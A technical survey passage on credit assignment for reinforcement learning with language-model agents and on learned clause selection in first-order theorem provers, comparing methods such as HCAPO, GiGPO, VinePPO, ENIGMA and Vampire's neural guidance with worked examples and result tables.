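COCOA's coefficients don't divide the reward among actions. In a successful key-and-door episode, the key and the door each get 1, for a total of 2. Li and colleagues list this among its shortcomings. Another they list is that an action can have a causal effect and still get no credit. In their skill-and-luck task, for example, the choice of branch gets no credit if the agent acts at random afterwards, because both branches then lead to a reward equally often.

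### Where hindsight helps

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found that COCOA is also noisy, because it applies the coefficients only to later rewards and credits each immediate reward to the action just taken, as REINFORCE does. They tested it on a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. That action changes the last reward by 0.04, while random rewards along the way give the total a standard deviation of about 0.7. COCOA learned slowly on this task even with exact hindsight probabilities. Their version, R-HCA, also weights the immediate reward by hindsight, and it learned much faster.

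They also compared both methods with an actor-critic method that uses generalized advantage estimation, in a game where the agent tries to catch a falling fruit. The agent could move only during an opening phase, and it received random rewards until it caught or missed the fruit. When the noise from these rewards was high and the agent could move only for the first four of 39 steps, R-HCA did well and the actor-critic method failed almost entirely. With a third as much noise, the actor-critic method did best at nearly every setting. It was also far better at Lunar Lander, a simulated landing with frequent, informative rewards.

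Hindsight therefore helped most when noisy rewards came between an action and its result. These experiments don't establish how much it would help in episodes with a single outcome reward, which have no such intermediate rewards, although the agent's later choices still add noise. The hindsight model also needs constant retraining because hindsight probabilities change with the policy.

### Rerunning from a midpoint

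Rerunning from a midpoint gives an estimate of that point's value, and *VinePPO* (2024) applies this idea to language models. The model writes a complete solution, then writes several alternative continuations from selected points in it. For each point, the share of continuations that reach the right answer is the estimated value. The credit for a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and PPO uses this credit instead of relying on a critic's estimate. The continuations are used only to estimate values, while a search algorithm would use them to find a better solution.

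These estimates have no systematic error, unlike a critic's, but they are noisy. Suppose we run eight rollouts from the start of the key-and-door task and eight from the state after taking the key. The two success rates should be 1/4 and 1/2, so the key's credit should be 0.25. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.23$$

The standard error is nearly as large as the credit, so the estimate would be zero or negative about one time in five. With 100 rollouts from each state, the standard error falls to 0.07. Many steps in a long solution matter less than the key does. If a step raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, we would need about 5,000 rollouts from the state before it and another 5,000 from the state after it to measure its credit with a standard error of 0.01.

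The compute required also grows with the number of steps. If we divide a 10,000-token solution into 50 steps and run eight rollouts from each, each rollout averages about 5,000 tokens. Together, the rollouts take about 2 million tokens, 200 times as many as the solution itself.

The computation used for reruns could instead be used for new episodes. Sixteen new episodes of the key-and-door task would estimate the key's credit with a standard error of about 0.09, lower than that of the sixteen reruns, because every episode includes that choice and leaving the key always returns 0. Reruns are more useful for decisions far into an episode. A model that solves the same problem again will almost never write the same first 5,000 tokens, so a new attempt provides little information about the step that followed them.

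Reruns also require a state the developer can restore. *VinePPO* notes that most reinforcement learning environments don't allow this, but text generation does. For a mathematical solution, the earlier text is essentially the whole state. A coding agent working on an isolated machine can restart from a saved copy of that machine. Restoring the copy doesn't undo emails the agent has sent or payments it has made. Live websites are also a problem because prices, search results and other people's messages change between runs.

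### Agents that pass through the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) looks for repeated states in episodes that the agent has already played. It starts from GRPO's group of attempts at the same task. As *State2State* (2026) describes it, GiGPO then finds states that occur in more than one attempt, which it calls anchor states, and compares the actions that the agent took there. Each action's advantage has two parts:

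$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega\,A^S(a_t)$$

$A^E$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. $A^S$ compares the action with the others from the same state, and $\omega$ sets its weight.

Suppose eight attempts at the key-and-door task turn out exactly as the odds predict. Four reach the door with the key. Two of these open it and succeed, and the other two walk on and fail. The average result for attempts at the door with the key is 1/2, so opening the door gets +1/2 and walking on gets −1/2 (leaving out any rescaling), which are the true advantages. The four that arrive without the key all fail, so their actions at the door get 0. The average result from a shared state serves as the baseline, in place of a critic's value. But credit for an action still depends on how the rest of the attempt went, so some noise from later choices remains.

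This comparison needs no extra rollouts. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) implements it with a hash table that groups actions by the state they were taken in, which adds very little overhead. The comparison works only where states recur. If a state occurs only once, there is no other action to compare, so $A^S$ is 0 and only GRPO's credit remains.

The designer decides which states count as the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the required component as an identifier that decides whether two states are equivalent. States will rarely match if it compares the agent's full text history, but if it compares only the current web page or room, it may group an agent that has the key with one that doesn't. By the earlier argument about baselines, such a mistake mainly adds noise to training. The mistake matters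 more if someone interprets the group difference as the effect of the action, because agents with the key may open the door and succeed more often.

### A model that judges its own past actions

HCAPO (hindsight credit assignment policy optimization), from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds the successful outcome of a finished attempt to the model's prompt, then measures the probability the model assigns to each action. The score $\pi_{\text{hind}}$ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens, converted back to a probability. The method needs neither reruns nor repeated states. Scoring took 8.3% of the training time because the model only has to score existing text.

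Hindsight credit assignment would divide the score by the action's probability before the outcome. HCAPO divides by the average score of all the actions in the same attempt and clips extreme values:

$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)},\ C_{\min},\ C_{\max}\right)$$

The method multiplies the reward by this ratio, with a discount for the number of steps remaining. It then normalizes the product within the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. A mask removes negative hindsight credit from successful attempts.

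Tan and colleagues justify the average with the rule that an action's prior probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. Their average instead runs over different actions in a single attempt, which can give quite different credit. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to three actions of a successful attempt:

| Action | Before the outcome | After the outcome | After divided by before | HCAPO's ratio |
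|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Look left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Open the door | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.75 |

Conditioning on the outcome triples the probability of taking the key and of opening the door, but leaves the probability of looking unchanged. HCAPO still gives looking as much weight as taking the key and more than opening the door, because it rewards actions that are probable given the outcome, even if they were just as probable without it.

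The method still did well in practice. The table gives success rates in percent for agents based on two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three training runs. Tan and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from earlier papers and used the same settings for their own method.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
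| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

HCAPO and GiGPO both beat GRPO by 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld and by 7 to 12 on WebShop, so assigning credit to single steps clearly helped. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is too small to rank them. It is less than a point on ALFWorld and 1.0 and 3.5 points on WebShop, while results for the same method varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

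On seven question sets that the agent answers with a search engine, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO with the 7B model. However, the seven HCAPO scores they list average 47.3%, almost the same as GiGPO's average.

Spreading the hindsight credit over neighbouring steps made it less precise but raised the 7B model's result on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, close to the 97.4% that SCALE reached with a critic. This may be because the scores for single steps are noisy, or because the household tasks depend on short sequences of actions that only work together, as Minsky thought the instructions of a program do.

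HCAPO also shortened agents' attempts on WebShop to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to agents taking fewer redundant actions, and report that the share of such actions fell during training. But they define a redundant action as one with a low hindsight score, and training rewards high hindsight scores. The shorter attempts are better evidence that agents cut redundant actions, although discounting the reward by the number of steps remaining could also favour shorter attempts.

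### Why the model's judgement is not a causal measurement

Meulemans and colleagues show that COCOA's coefficients equal the causal effect of intervening on the action, provided that the agent observes the full state. The coefficients average over chance events, such as a door sticking, so they don't measure what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck.

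HCAPO's scores have no such guarantee. They come from what the model has learned about similar situations, not from what happened when the agent acted differently. In the server example, a model given a log in which the server recovered after a restart may well assign the restart a high probability, because restarts often fix servers. The score would be the same whether restarting was the better or the worse choice, since the log would be the same either way.

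Hindsight can also make a lucky guess look like a good decision. If an agent picks one of ten identical boxes and finds the key, a model given the key's location will assign that pick a very high probability. Reinforcing the pick won't help when the key is in a different box next time. Zhang says more generally that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from causal contribution, and calls HCAPO's estimate "model-relative".

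The same applies to C3, which has a language model predict how an attempt would have gone with one turn replaced by a default. The score is the actual reward minus the predicted one, so it changes if the designer picks another default or another model. Zhang argues that such scores hold only relative to the model unless someone calibrates them against real reruns that restore an earlier state and change the turn. A few hundred reruns on a sample of turns could expose large errors in the scores, with far less compute than rerunning every turn.

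## Clause selection in theorem provers: labels from finished proofs

For every statement a theorem prover derives, it stores the rule and the earlier statements that it used. Once it finds a proof, it can trace back through this record to identify which of its thousands of steps the proof contains. A language model's output doesn't record which steps the answer depended on, so the methods above have to estimate this. Each proof attempt is an episode, and the natural outcome reward is 1 for finding a proof and 0 otherwise. But researchers can also use one successful attempt to label individual steps, without a critic or any reruns.

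### Proof by contradiction

The leading provers for first-order logic, such as E and Vampire, assume that the conjecture is false and look for a contradiction. They first rewrite the axioms and the negated conjecture as *clauses*, which are simple statements or their negations joined by "or". For example, "If the agent has the key (K), the door opens (D)" becomes ¬K ∨ D, which means that the agent doesn't have the key or the door opens. Real clauses also contain variables and equations, which the example below leaves out.

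The prover derives new clauses by combining old ones. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the prover can remove that pair and join whatever remains. For example, K and ¬K ∨ D give D. Combining D with ¬D leaves nothing, and this *empty clause* is the contradiction that completes the proof.

The prover searches with a *given-clause loop*. It keeps a *passive* set, which starts with all the input clauses, and an *active* set, which starts empty. In each round it selects one passive clause, moves it to the active set, combines it with the active clauses wherever a rule applies, and adds the results to the passive set. It stops when it derives the empty clause or runs out of time.

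Suppose the axioms are K, ¬K ∨ A (an agent with the key sets off the alarm), ¬K ∨ D, and ¬D ∨ R (if the door opens, the agent gets the reward). The conjecture is R, so the prover adds ¬R. If it always selects the shortest clause, and the oldest in a tie, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Selected clause | New clauses | In the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | yes |
| 2 | ¬R | none | yes |
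| 3 | ¬K ∨ A | A | no |
| 4 | A | none | no |
| 5 | ¬K ∨ D | D | yes |
| 6 | D | none | yes |
| 7 | ¬D ∨ R | ¬D, ¬K ∨ R, R | yes |
| 8 | ¬D | the empty clause | yes |

The prover derived the empty clause from D and ¬D. It had derived D from K and ¬K ∨ D, and ¬D from ¬D ∨ R and ¬R. All six are proof clauses, meaning they appear in the proof the prover found. The two selections about the alarm were wasted. The clauses ¬K ∨ R and R were still in the passive set when the search ended.

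### Why clause selection dominates the search

A newly selected clause can combine with any active one, so the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of selections. After 1,000 selections there are about 500,000 pairs. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) gives figures for Vampire on problems that involve theories such as arithmetic and arrays. In 734 successful attempts, the prover selected 3.9 million clauses, of which 30,000 appeared in a proof. REINFORCE would give the same credit to all the selections in an attempt, an average of about 5,300, although only about 41 of them were proof clauses.

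Provers traditionally choose clauses by age and weight. Selecting the oldest clause ensures that every clause is eventually selected. Selecting the clause with the lowest weight, usually the one with the fewest symbols, helps because small clauses tend to lead to other small clauses, and the prover's goal is to derive the empty clause, the smallest of all. The prover keeps a queue sorted by each criterion and alternates between them in a fixed ratio, such as ten selections by weight for every one by age. Neither criterion depends on what the clause means or which theorem the prover is trying to prove.

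### ENIGMA

Researchers have tried to learn better choices from earlier proofs since the 1990s. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stephan Schulz built the prover E so that patterns from related proof searches could guide it. ENIGMA, a family of systems built on E from 2017 onwards, made the approach work on large libraries.

ENIGMA labels selected clauses that appear in the proof as positive examples and all other selected clauses as negative (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, 2023). Clauses that the prover never selected get no label, which reduces the examples from the millions of clauses a prover may generate to the thousands it selects. In the example above, the six proof clauses are positive, ¬K ∨ A and A are negative, and ¬K ∨ R and R are unlabelled.

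A classifier then learns to predict the label from features of the clause and the conjecture, such as how often certain combinations of symbols occur. It can select every clause, or alternate with E's usual strategy and select about half of them. The guided prover solves new problems, and the researchers add labels from those proofs to the training data for the next classifier.

Jakubův and Urban (2019) ran this loop on 57,880 problems from the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics. Their classifiers were sets of decision trees. The table shows how many problems E solved with ten seconds for each:

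| Round of training | Classifier alone | Classifier and usual strategy together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,933 | 14,933 |
| 1 | 16,574 | 20,366 |
| 2 | 21,564 | 22,839 |
| 3 | 22,413 | 23,467 |
| 4 | 22,910 | 23,753 |

The first classifier on its own solved 4,364 problems that E's usual strategy had missed, but it failed on 2,723 that the strategy had solved. Alternating between the two reduced those losses to 782. With deeper decision trees, the prover solved 25,397 problems in the fourth round, 70% more than E had solved without learning. Jakubův and Urban trained and tested on the same library, so later totals include problems whose proofs were already in the training data. Still, the guided prover had to solve each new problem once before that problem could contribute a label.

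In 2023, Jakubův and colleagues reported that a large collection of learned and conventional methods could prove 75% of the library's theorems when given the facts used in the human-written proofs, up from 56% about ten years earlier. They had run the loop of proving and retraining for several months.

### An update at every selection

Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, started from reinforcement learning instead of classification. The action at each step is to select one of the passive clauses. A neural network gives every clause $C$ a score $l_C$, and the scores define a policy over the passive set $\mathcal{P}$:

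$$\pi_C = \frac{e^{l_C}}{\sum_{D \in \mathcal{P}} e^{l_D}}$$

The most faithful reward would be zero until the prover derives the empty clause. Suda argues that an agent could learn from such a sparse reward only through massive trial and error and learned state values. The design rules out state values because it treats every moment of the search as the same state. A prover's actual state consists of two very large, unstructured sets of clauses, and scores that changed with it would force the prover to keep re-sorting its queue. The network therefore gives each clause a single score that stays fixed throughout the search.

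Instead, Suda waits until an attempt succeeds and then gives every proof clause a reward of 1 and every other clause 0. If $\mathcal{P}_i^+$ is the set of proof clauses that were in the passive set at step $i$, the update for that step is

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_i^+|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{P}_i^+} \nabla \log \pi_C$$

This is the REINFORCE update derived earlier, averaged over all the proof clauses the prover could have selected. If there are $m$ of them, then before scaling by the learning rate, the update adds $1/m - \pi_C$ to the score of each proof clause and subtracts $\pi_C$ from the score of every other clause. For example, if four clauses have equal scores and two are in the proof, each has a probability of 1/4, so the score of each proof clause rises by 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and the scores of the others fall by 1/4 each.

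The formula pushes the available proof clauses toward equal probabilities. If two proof clauses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and a third, useless clause has 0.1, the changes are −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1. Reducing the first proof clause's lead over the second makes sense when scores are fixed, because the prover will eventually have to select both.

A proof clause also contributes to training at every step it spends in the passive set. One that stays there for 1,000 steps contributes 1,000 times, so training concentrates on the proof clauses that the prover was slow to select. Suda averages the updates over the steps of an attempt and then over the solved problems, which prevents long searches from dominating.

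### How this differs from REINFORCE, ENIGMA and TRAIL

Step 3 of the worked refutation shows how much the method differs from pure reinforcement learning. The prover selected the alarm clause, ¬K ∨ A, when ¬K ∨ D and ¬D ∨ R were also available. Suppose all three had equal scores. REINFORCE with a single reward for the finished proof would make the alarm clause more likely, because the attempt succeeded. If the alarm clause got a reward of 0 instead, REINFORCE would change nothing. Suda's formula raises the scores of the two proof clauses by 1/6 each and lowers the alarm clause's score by 1/3, so the prover also learns from clauses it didn't select.

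Other parts of the method also come from supervised learning. The first training data usually come from Vampire's ordinary strategy, and the network trains on each batch repeatedly until it stops improving on a held-out fifth of the attempts. The prover selects the clause with the highest score, sometimes after adding random noise, rather than sampling from the policy. The method therefore resembles imitating successful searches with their mistakes removed more than it resembles trial and error.

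ENIGMA uses the same kind of positive examples but pools all the clauses selected during an attempt, regardless of when each was available. Suda treats each step as a separate choice among all the clauses in the passive set, including those the prover never selected, which ENIGMA leaves unlabeled. The two gradient formulas are still nearly the same. In practice, ENIGMA works best alongside a conventional strategy, whereas Suda's network selects every clause by itself. Suda left a direct experimental comparison of the two learning methods to future work.

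TRAIL, another learned guide for this kind of prover, also takes its training formula from policy gradients. According to Suda, it uses an attention mechanism to account for how the search has developed, so how highly it ranks a clause can change as the search continues.

### Results on TPTP

The network has to be fast because Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds. A graph neural network analyses the input problem once, at the start, without using the names of symbols. Two smaller networks, which are learned counterparts of age and weight, then process each new clause, one following its derivation and the other its syntax. A final layer combines their outputs with 12 simple features, including the ordinary age and weight, into a single score. Even so, the full network used more than a third of the prover's computing budget.

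Suda tested it on TPTP, a library of problems from many fields, which is a hard test for machine learning because the problems have little in common. Suda randomly chose 15,000 of the 19,477 first-order problems for training and kept the rest for testing, with about ten seconds for each attempt. After 24 rounds, the guided prover solved 17.8% more test problems than Vampire's default strategy.

A second training session, with five randomized attempts at each problem, raised the gain to 20%. It was meant to give more weight to problems that the prover had only recently solved, but Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) later reported in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* that a programming error had kept these weights from affecting the training. The extra gain therefore probably came from the additional attempts and from reusing older proofs.

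On test problems that both versions solved, the guided prover needed 5.5 times fewer selections on average, and it needed more than the default in only 7.2% of cases. This is the most direct evidence that the labels improved the choice of clauses, since faster code can't reduce the number of selections.

In a longer run on the whole library, with about 39 seconds per attempt, the guided prover solved 130 problems that no known system had solved in TPTP's latest evaluation. For 49 of them, Suda found no record of any system ever having solved the problem. There was no separate test set, but the default strategy that supplied the first proofs had solved none of the 130, so solving each one required the network to generalize from other problems.

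### Four problem collections and whole portfolios

Chvalovský and colleagues repeated the training on TPTP and on problems from Mizar, Isabelle and Coq, three systems for writing formal proofs. Tools called hammers pass some of the unfinished steps in these proofs to automatic provers. The table shows how many problems Vampire solved in about 12 seconds each. The researchers kept no TPTP problems aside for testing, so the TPTP row shows results on the training problems.

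| Collection | Problems | Default strategy | With learned guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (training) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar (test) | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle (test) | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq (test) | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The gain on the Coq training problems was much larger, at 248%. Chvalovský and colleagues suggest that the stricter test may explain the difference. They took the Coq test problems from separate packages, so closely related lemmas couldn't appear in both the training and test sets.

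Good clause selection can make up for a less efficient inference system. Vampire normally restricts which inferences it draws, to limit the number of new clauses. Without those restrictions it solved 40.4% of TPTP, compared with 55.3% for the default strategy. Learned guidance raised the unrestricted version to 61.3% and the default strategy to 70.3%.

Provers run a *portfolio* of strategies one after another, because a problem that one cannot solve may be easy for another. Chvalovský and colleagues chose five complementary strategies and trained a network to guide each one. Guidance improved the individual strategies by 24.0% on average, but all five together by only 13.9%. After 20 days of automatic search for new strategies, a portfolio of plain and guided strategies solved 4.1% more problems than a portfolio of only plain ones. The advantage rose to 12.2% when each portfolio had only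 about 12 seconds per problem. Given enough time, other strategies can therefore solve many of the problems that guidance helps a single strategy solve.

### Other proofs of the same theorem

All of these results rely on labels that record whether a clause appeared in one particular proof. This is a proxy for whether selecting the clause will help the prover find a proof. At step 8 of the worked refutation, the prover selected ¬D rather than R only because it had derived ¬D first. R was just as useful, since combining it with ¬R also gives the empty clause. The prover needed only one of the two clauses, as with the spare key in the earlier example.

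ENIGMA would leave R unlabelled, but Suda's formula would penalize it. If the three passive clauses at that step had equal scores, ¬D would gain 2/3, while R and ¬K ∨ R would each lose 1/3. Labels can also miss selected clauses that the prover uses only to delete redundant ones. These clauses make the search shorter but don't appear in the proof.

Real problems often have more than one proof. In *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance*, Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues (2021) had between one and several hundred proofs for each problem they had solved. Chvalovský and colleagues also describe a problem for which networks trained on TPTP and on Mizar led Vampire to different proofs.

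The usual remedy is to learn from several proofs. Goertzel and colleagues used up to three per problem, chosen at random, so that a clause missing from one proof could still get a positive label from another. Training can also average conflicting labels. In *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer*, Suda (2021) used a network whose only input was how a clause was derived, so it could not always distinguish clauses from different searches. If such clauses had a total weight of 3 as positive examples and 1 as negative examples, their label was 0.75. These measures reduce the error, but they only help with proofs that the prover has found. None of these experiments isolates the measures' effect on the number of problems solved.

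### Problems without a proof

A failed attempt has no proof clauses, so this labelling rule produces no labels from it. Hard collections lose the most labels this way. Vampire's default strategy solved only 2,813 of the 30,000 Coq training problems, so more than 90% of them supplied no labels for the first round. Chvalovský and colleagues had doubled this training set for that reason. The easiest problems supply no labels either. In one of Suda's sessions, the default strategy solved 6,529 problems, but only 5,560 gave usable examples because the prover finished the others without having to select a clause.

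Repeated proving and retraining is the main remedy. In the best round, Vampire solved 9,799 of the Coq training problems, more than three times as many as at the start. The loop needs some initial successes, but they don't have to come from a good strategy. One session that Suda started from a random network still overtook the default strategy, because TPTP contains enough easy problems that even an almost random search can solve some. Its final result was lower than when training began with the default strategy's proofs.

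Retraining on guided proofs gives a classifier few examples of the mistakes it must learn to avoid, because a well-guided search makes few of them. In the 2021 experiments with arithmetic and arrays, Suda therefore took problems that only guided versions of Vampire had solved and added clauses from the unguided version's failed attempts as negative examples. The number of solved problems rose from 1,268 to 1,394. This method works only if some version has already solved the problem. The next section describes methods that can learn from unsolved problems.

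### Accuracy is not the number of problems solved

A classifier can predict the labels well and still guide a search badly. Suda's 2021 classifier recognized 86% of the positive examples and 81% of the negative ones in held-out data. When it alone selected clauses, Vampire solved at most 190 problems, compared with 756 for the unguided strategy.

Proof clauses are so rare that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. If the same rates applied to the 3.9 million selected clauses, the classifier would recommend about 26,000 proof clauses and 735,000 others, so only about one recommendation in 30 would be right. Missed proof clauses are also a problem. If the errors were independent, the classifier would recognize all the clauses in a 20-clause proof only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Suda found that it rejected at least one proof clause in most held-out problems. Each selection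 also affects which clauses the prover generates next, so a poor choice leads to clauses unlike those in the training data.

*ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020) compared decision trees with graph neural networks on Mizar. After three rounds, the neural network recognized 91.3% of positive and 79.6% of negative examples, and the trees 80.5% and 79.2%. But E solved more problems with the trees (24,347) than with the network (23,262). Speed could be part of the reason, since the network takes longer to evaluate a clause, but the trees kept a small lead when the limit was 5,000 generated clauses instead of ten seconds. Jakubův and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the problems it had newly solved, so the two models were tested on different problems, and the difference in accuracy may be smaller than it looks.

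One remedy is to rely less on the classifier. Suda had Vampire alternate between two pools, one with all the passive clauses and one with only those the classifier had approved, and choose within each by age and weight. With the same classifier, Vampire then solved 1,036 problems, 37% more than without it. Lowering the approval threshold, so that the classifier rejected fewer proof clauses, increased this to 1,066.

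Accuracy can still be a good guide when choosing between versions of one model. Suda tested versions from different stages of the same training run and found that the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data also solved the most new problems. Counting the solved problems took about 60 core-hours for each of 20 versions, which is why developers prefer to rely on prediction error. The results above suggest that they should be more careful when comparing different kinds of model or different ways of using one.

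### Learning the encoding

A label also doesn't indicate why a clause was useful. The clause may have been a good mathematical step, or it may have had a form that happens to be useful in one collection. Chvalovský and colleagues tested this by using the network from each collection on the other three. As a network improved on its own collection, it got worse on the others, until Vampire did worse with it than with no guidance. The one exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped on Mizar problems. But 1,840 of the TPTP problems come from Mizar, and a network trained without them soon did worse than the default strategy too.

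They suspect that the networks learned how each collection encodes its problems. Mizar and Isabelle attach types such as "integer" to mathematical objects. In the provers' language, the Mizar problems express these types as extra conditions, while the Isabelle problems mark the terms themselves. A network can therefore receive quite different inputs for two statements with the same mathematical content.

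In one TPTP proof, the network trained on TPTP put the last proof clause at the top of the queue as soon as Vampire derived it, while the network trained on Coq would have put it at about position 8,000. Encoding may not fully explain such errors. The network trained on Mizar also failed on a TPTP problem that came from Mizar but included many unnecessary facts, possibly because its training problems contained only the facts needed for the human-written proof. Chvalovský and colleagues examined individual problems but found no single dominant cause.

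Results from ENIGMA fit the idea that the format matters more than the mathematics. Jakubův and colleagues tested their strongest method on 13,370 theorems from articles added to the Mizar library after the version used for training. The theorems contained much new terminology, but E with this guidance still solved 58.2% more of them than standard E, about the same as its 56.1% advantage on the old version. The method used only the structure of formulas, not the names of symbols, so new names alone couldn't affect its guidance.

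Training on all the collections together avoids most of the loss. Chvalovský and colleagues trained one network on 75,500 problems from all four. Training took 17 days, compared with about a day and a half for TPTP alone. On each collection, the network solved 95.3% to 101.4% as many problems as the network specialized for that collection. A single small network can learn to guide Vampire in all four formats, but this doesn't show that it would help with a fifth format.

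## Failed proof searches and partly correct proofs

The labelling rules in the last section require a finished proof, but failed attempts can also provide training data. In a failed search, the prover has still derived thousands of clauses and has a complete derivation of each one, so researchers have trained on these clauses by treating them as goals. A language model's failed proof may contain many correct steps before its first mistake, and researchers have used these by scoring them separately from the errors.

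### Changing the goal after the attempt

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. If only scoring earns a reward, a standard algorithm learns little from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight experience replay stores the shot twice, once as a failure to hit the net and once as a success at hitting the spot where the puck went. Hindsight credit assignment, described earlier, re-evaluates the actions for the original goal, whereas this method keeps the actions and changes the goal.

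The agent's policy takes the goal as an extra input, so it can learn to hit many different spots and apply that skill to the net. Relabelling works because the goal affects which shot the player chooses but not where a given shot goes. The learning algorithm must learn from actions that its current policy wouldn't have chosen, since a player aiming at the new spot might have shot differently. The designer also needs a rule that takes any state and finds a goal that the state satisfies.

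In one test, the agent flipped one bit per step in a row of bits and received −1 at every step until the row matched a random target. Without relabelling, it solved rows of up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved rows of 50 bits, which have about $10^{15}$ possible patterns. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. Relabelling worked best when the new goals were states that the arm had reached later in the same episode.

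*ARCHER* (2018) argues that relabelled experience biases learning by making the replayed events seem more likely than they were. For example, if the puck reached the right-hand corner only because it bounced off someone's skate, the relabelled shot looks like a reliable way to get it there. Theorem provers don't have this problem, because the same inference from the same clauses always gives the same result.

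### Derived clauses as goals

*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to first-order provers. Any clause that a prover derives follows from the input clauses, so adding the clause's negation to the input gives a contradiction, and the prover already has nearly all of the proof. The clause's ancestors, the clauses from which the prover derived it, become positive examples for this new goal, and other derived clauses become negative examples.

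Suppose the prover in the earlier example runs out of time after step 6. It has derived A (the alarm goes off) and D (the door opens) but not the empty clause. Relabelling gives the following examples:

| New goal | Positive examples | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| A | K, ¬K ∨ A | D |
| D | K, ¬K ∨ D | A |

The alarm clause, ¬K ∨ A, is now a positive example even though it is useless for proving R. This does no harm as long as the network can distinguish between the goals, so its input includes the goal as well as the clause and the negated conjecture. In a real search, the goal is the empty clause.

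Aygün and colleagues started with a simple prover and randomly initialized networks. The prover attempted every conjecture repeatedly, with time limits from 3 seconds to 51 minutes. After each attempt, the researchers sampled pairs of clauses and goals for training. Once the networks were partly trained, the prover used their scores for 9 of every 13 selections, on average, and made the other 4 by weight or age.

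### Trivial and unnatural goals

Both goals in the table took a single inference, so the network learns very little from them. Aygün and colleagues often saw other derived clauses with more than 300 symbols, and a few with more than 6,000. Such clauses have little in common with the empty clause, which has no symbols. There are also far too many examples to use, since $n$ derived clauses give about $n^2$ pairs of a goal and a positive example.

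They therefore fix the share of training examples for goals of each size $s$, measured in symbols:

$$w_s = \frac{1}{\ln(s+e)} - \frac{1}{\ln(s+e+1)}$$

Goals of size 1 get a share of about 12%, goals of size 10 get 1.1%, and goals of size 100 get 0.05%. The shares fall slowly enough that sizes above 100 account for 22% in total, which keeps some variety in the training data.

Size is only a rough guide to which goals are worth learning from. The rule doesn't depend on how many inferences a goal took or whether a mathematician would care about it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding an agent for every new state it reaches works in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting.

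Many of the new goals also depend on assuming that the conjecture is false. At step 7 of the earlier example, the prover derived ¬D from ¬D ∨ R and the negated conjecture ¬R. The relabelled theorem is that the door stays shut if the agent gets no reward. If the conjecture is true, nobody needs to know what would follow if it were false, but a prover that works by contradiction has to make this kind of inference. Aygün and colleagues contrast their goals with the artificial theorems that earlier work generated from the axioms. Those theorems could be very different from the conjectures to be proved, whereas relabelled goals at least come from attempts at those conjectures.

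### Results on 1,116 conjectures

Aygün and colleagues used 20 groups of TPTP problems without equations and trained separate networks on each group for seven days. They compared the full method with the same prover without learning, with a version that learned only from finished proofs, and with E. The table shows how many conjectures each proved:

| Problems | Number | No learning | Finished proofs only | With relabelling | E, one hour | E, seven days |
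|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory (FLD1, FLD2) | 278 | 15 | 20 | 152 | 156 | 172 |
| Geometry (GEO6) | 164 | 86 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Logical calculi (LCL4) | 168 | 35 | 120 | 155 | 134 | 153 |
| The other 16 groups | 506 | 354 | 449 | 478 | 481 | 483 |
| Total | 1,116 | 490 | 753 | 949 | 935 | 972 |

Two thirds of the gain from relabelling came from field theory, where the prover initially solved only 15 of 278 problems and so had few proofs to learn from. In geometry, learning from finished proofs alone was enough for the prover to solve every problem. These results are consistent with relabelling mainly making up for a shortage of finished proofs.

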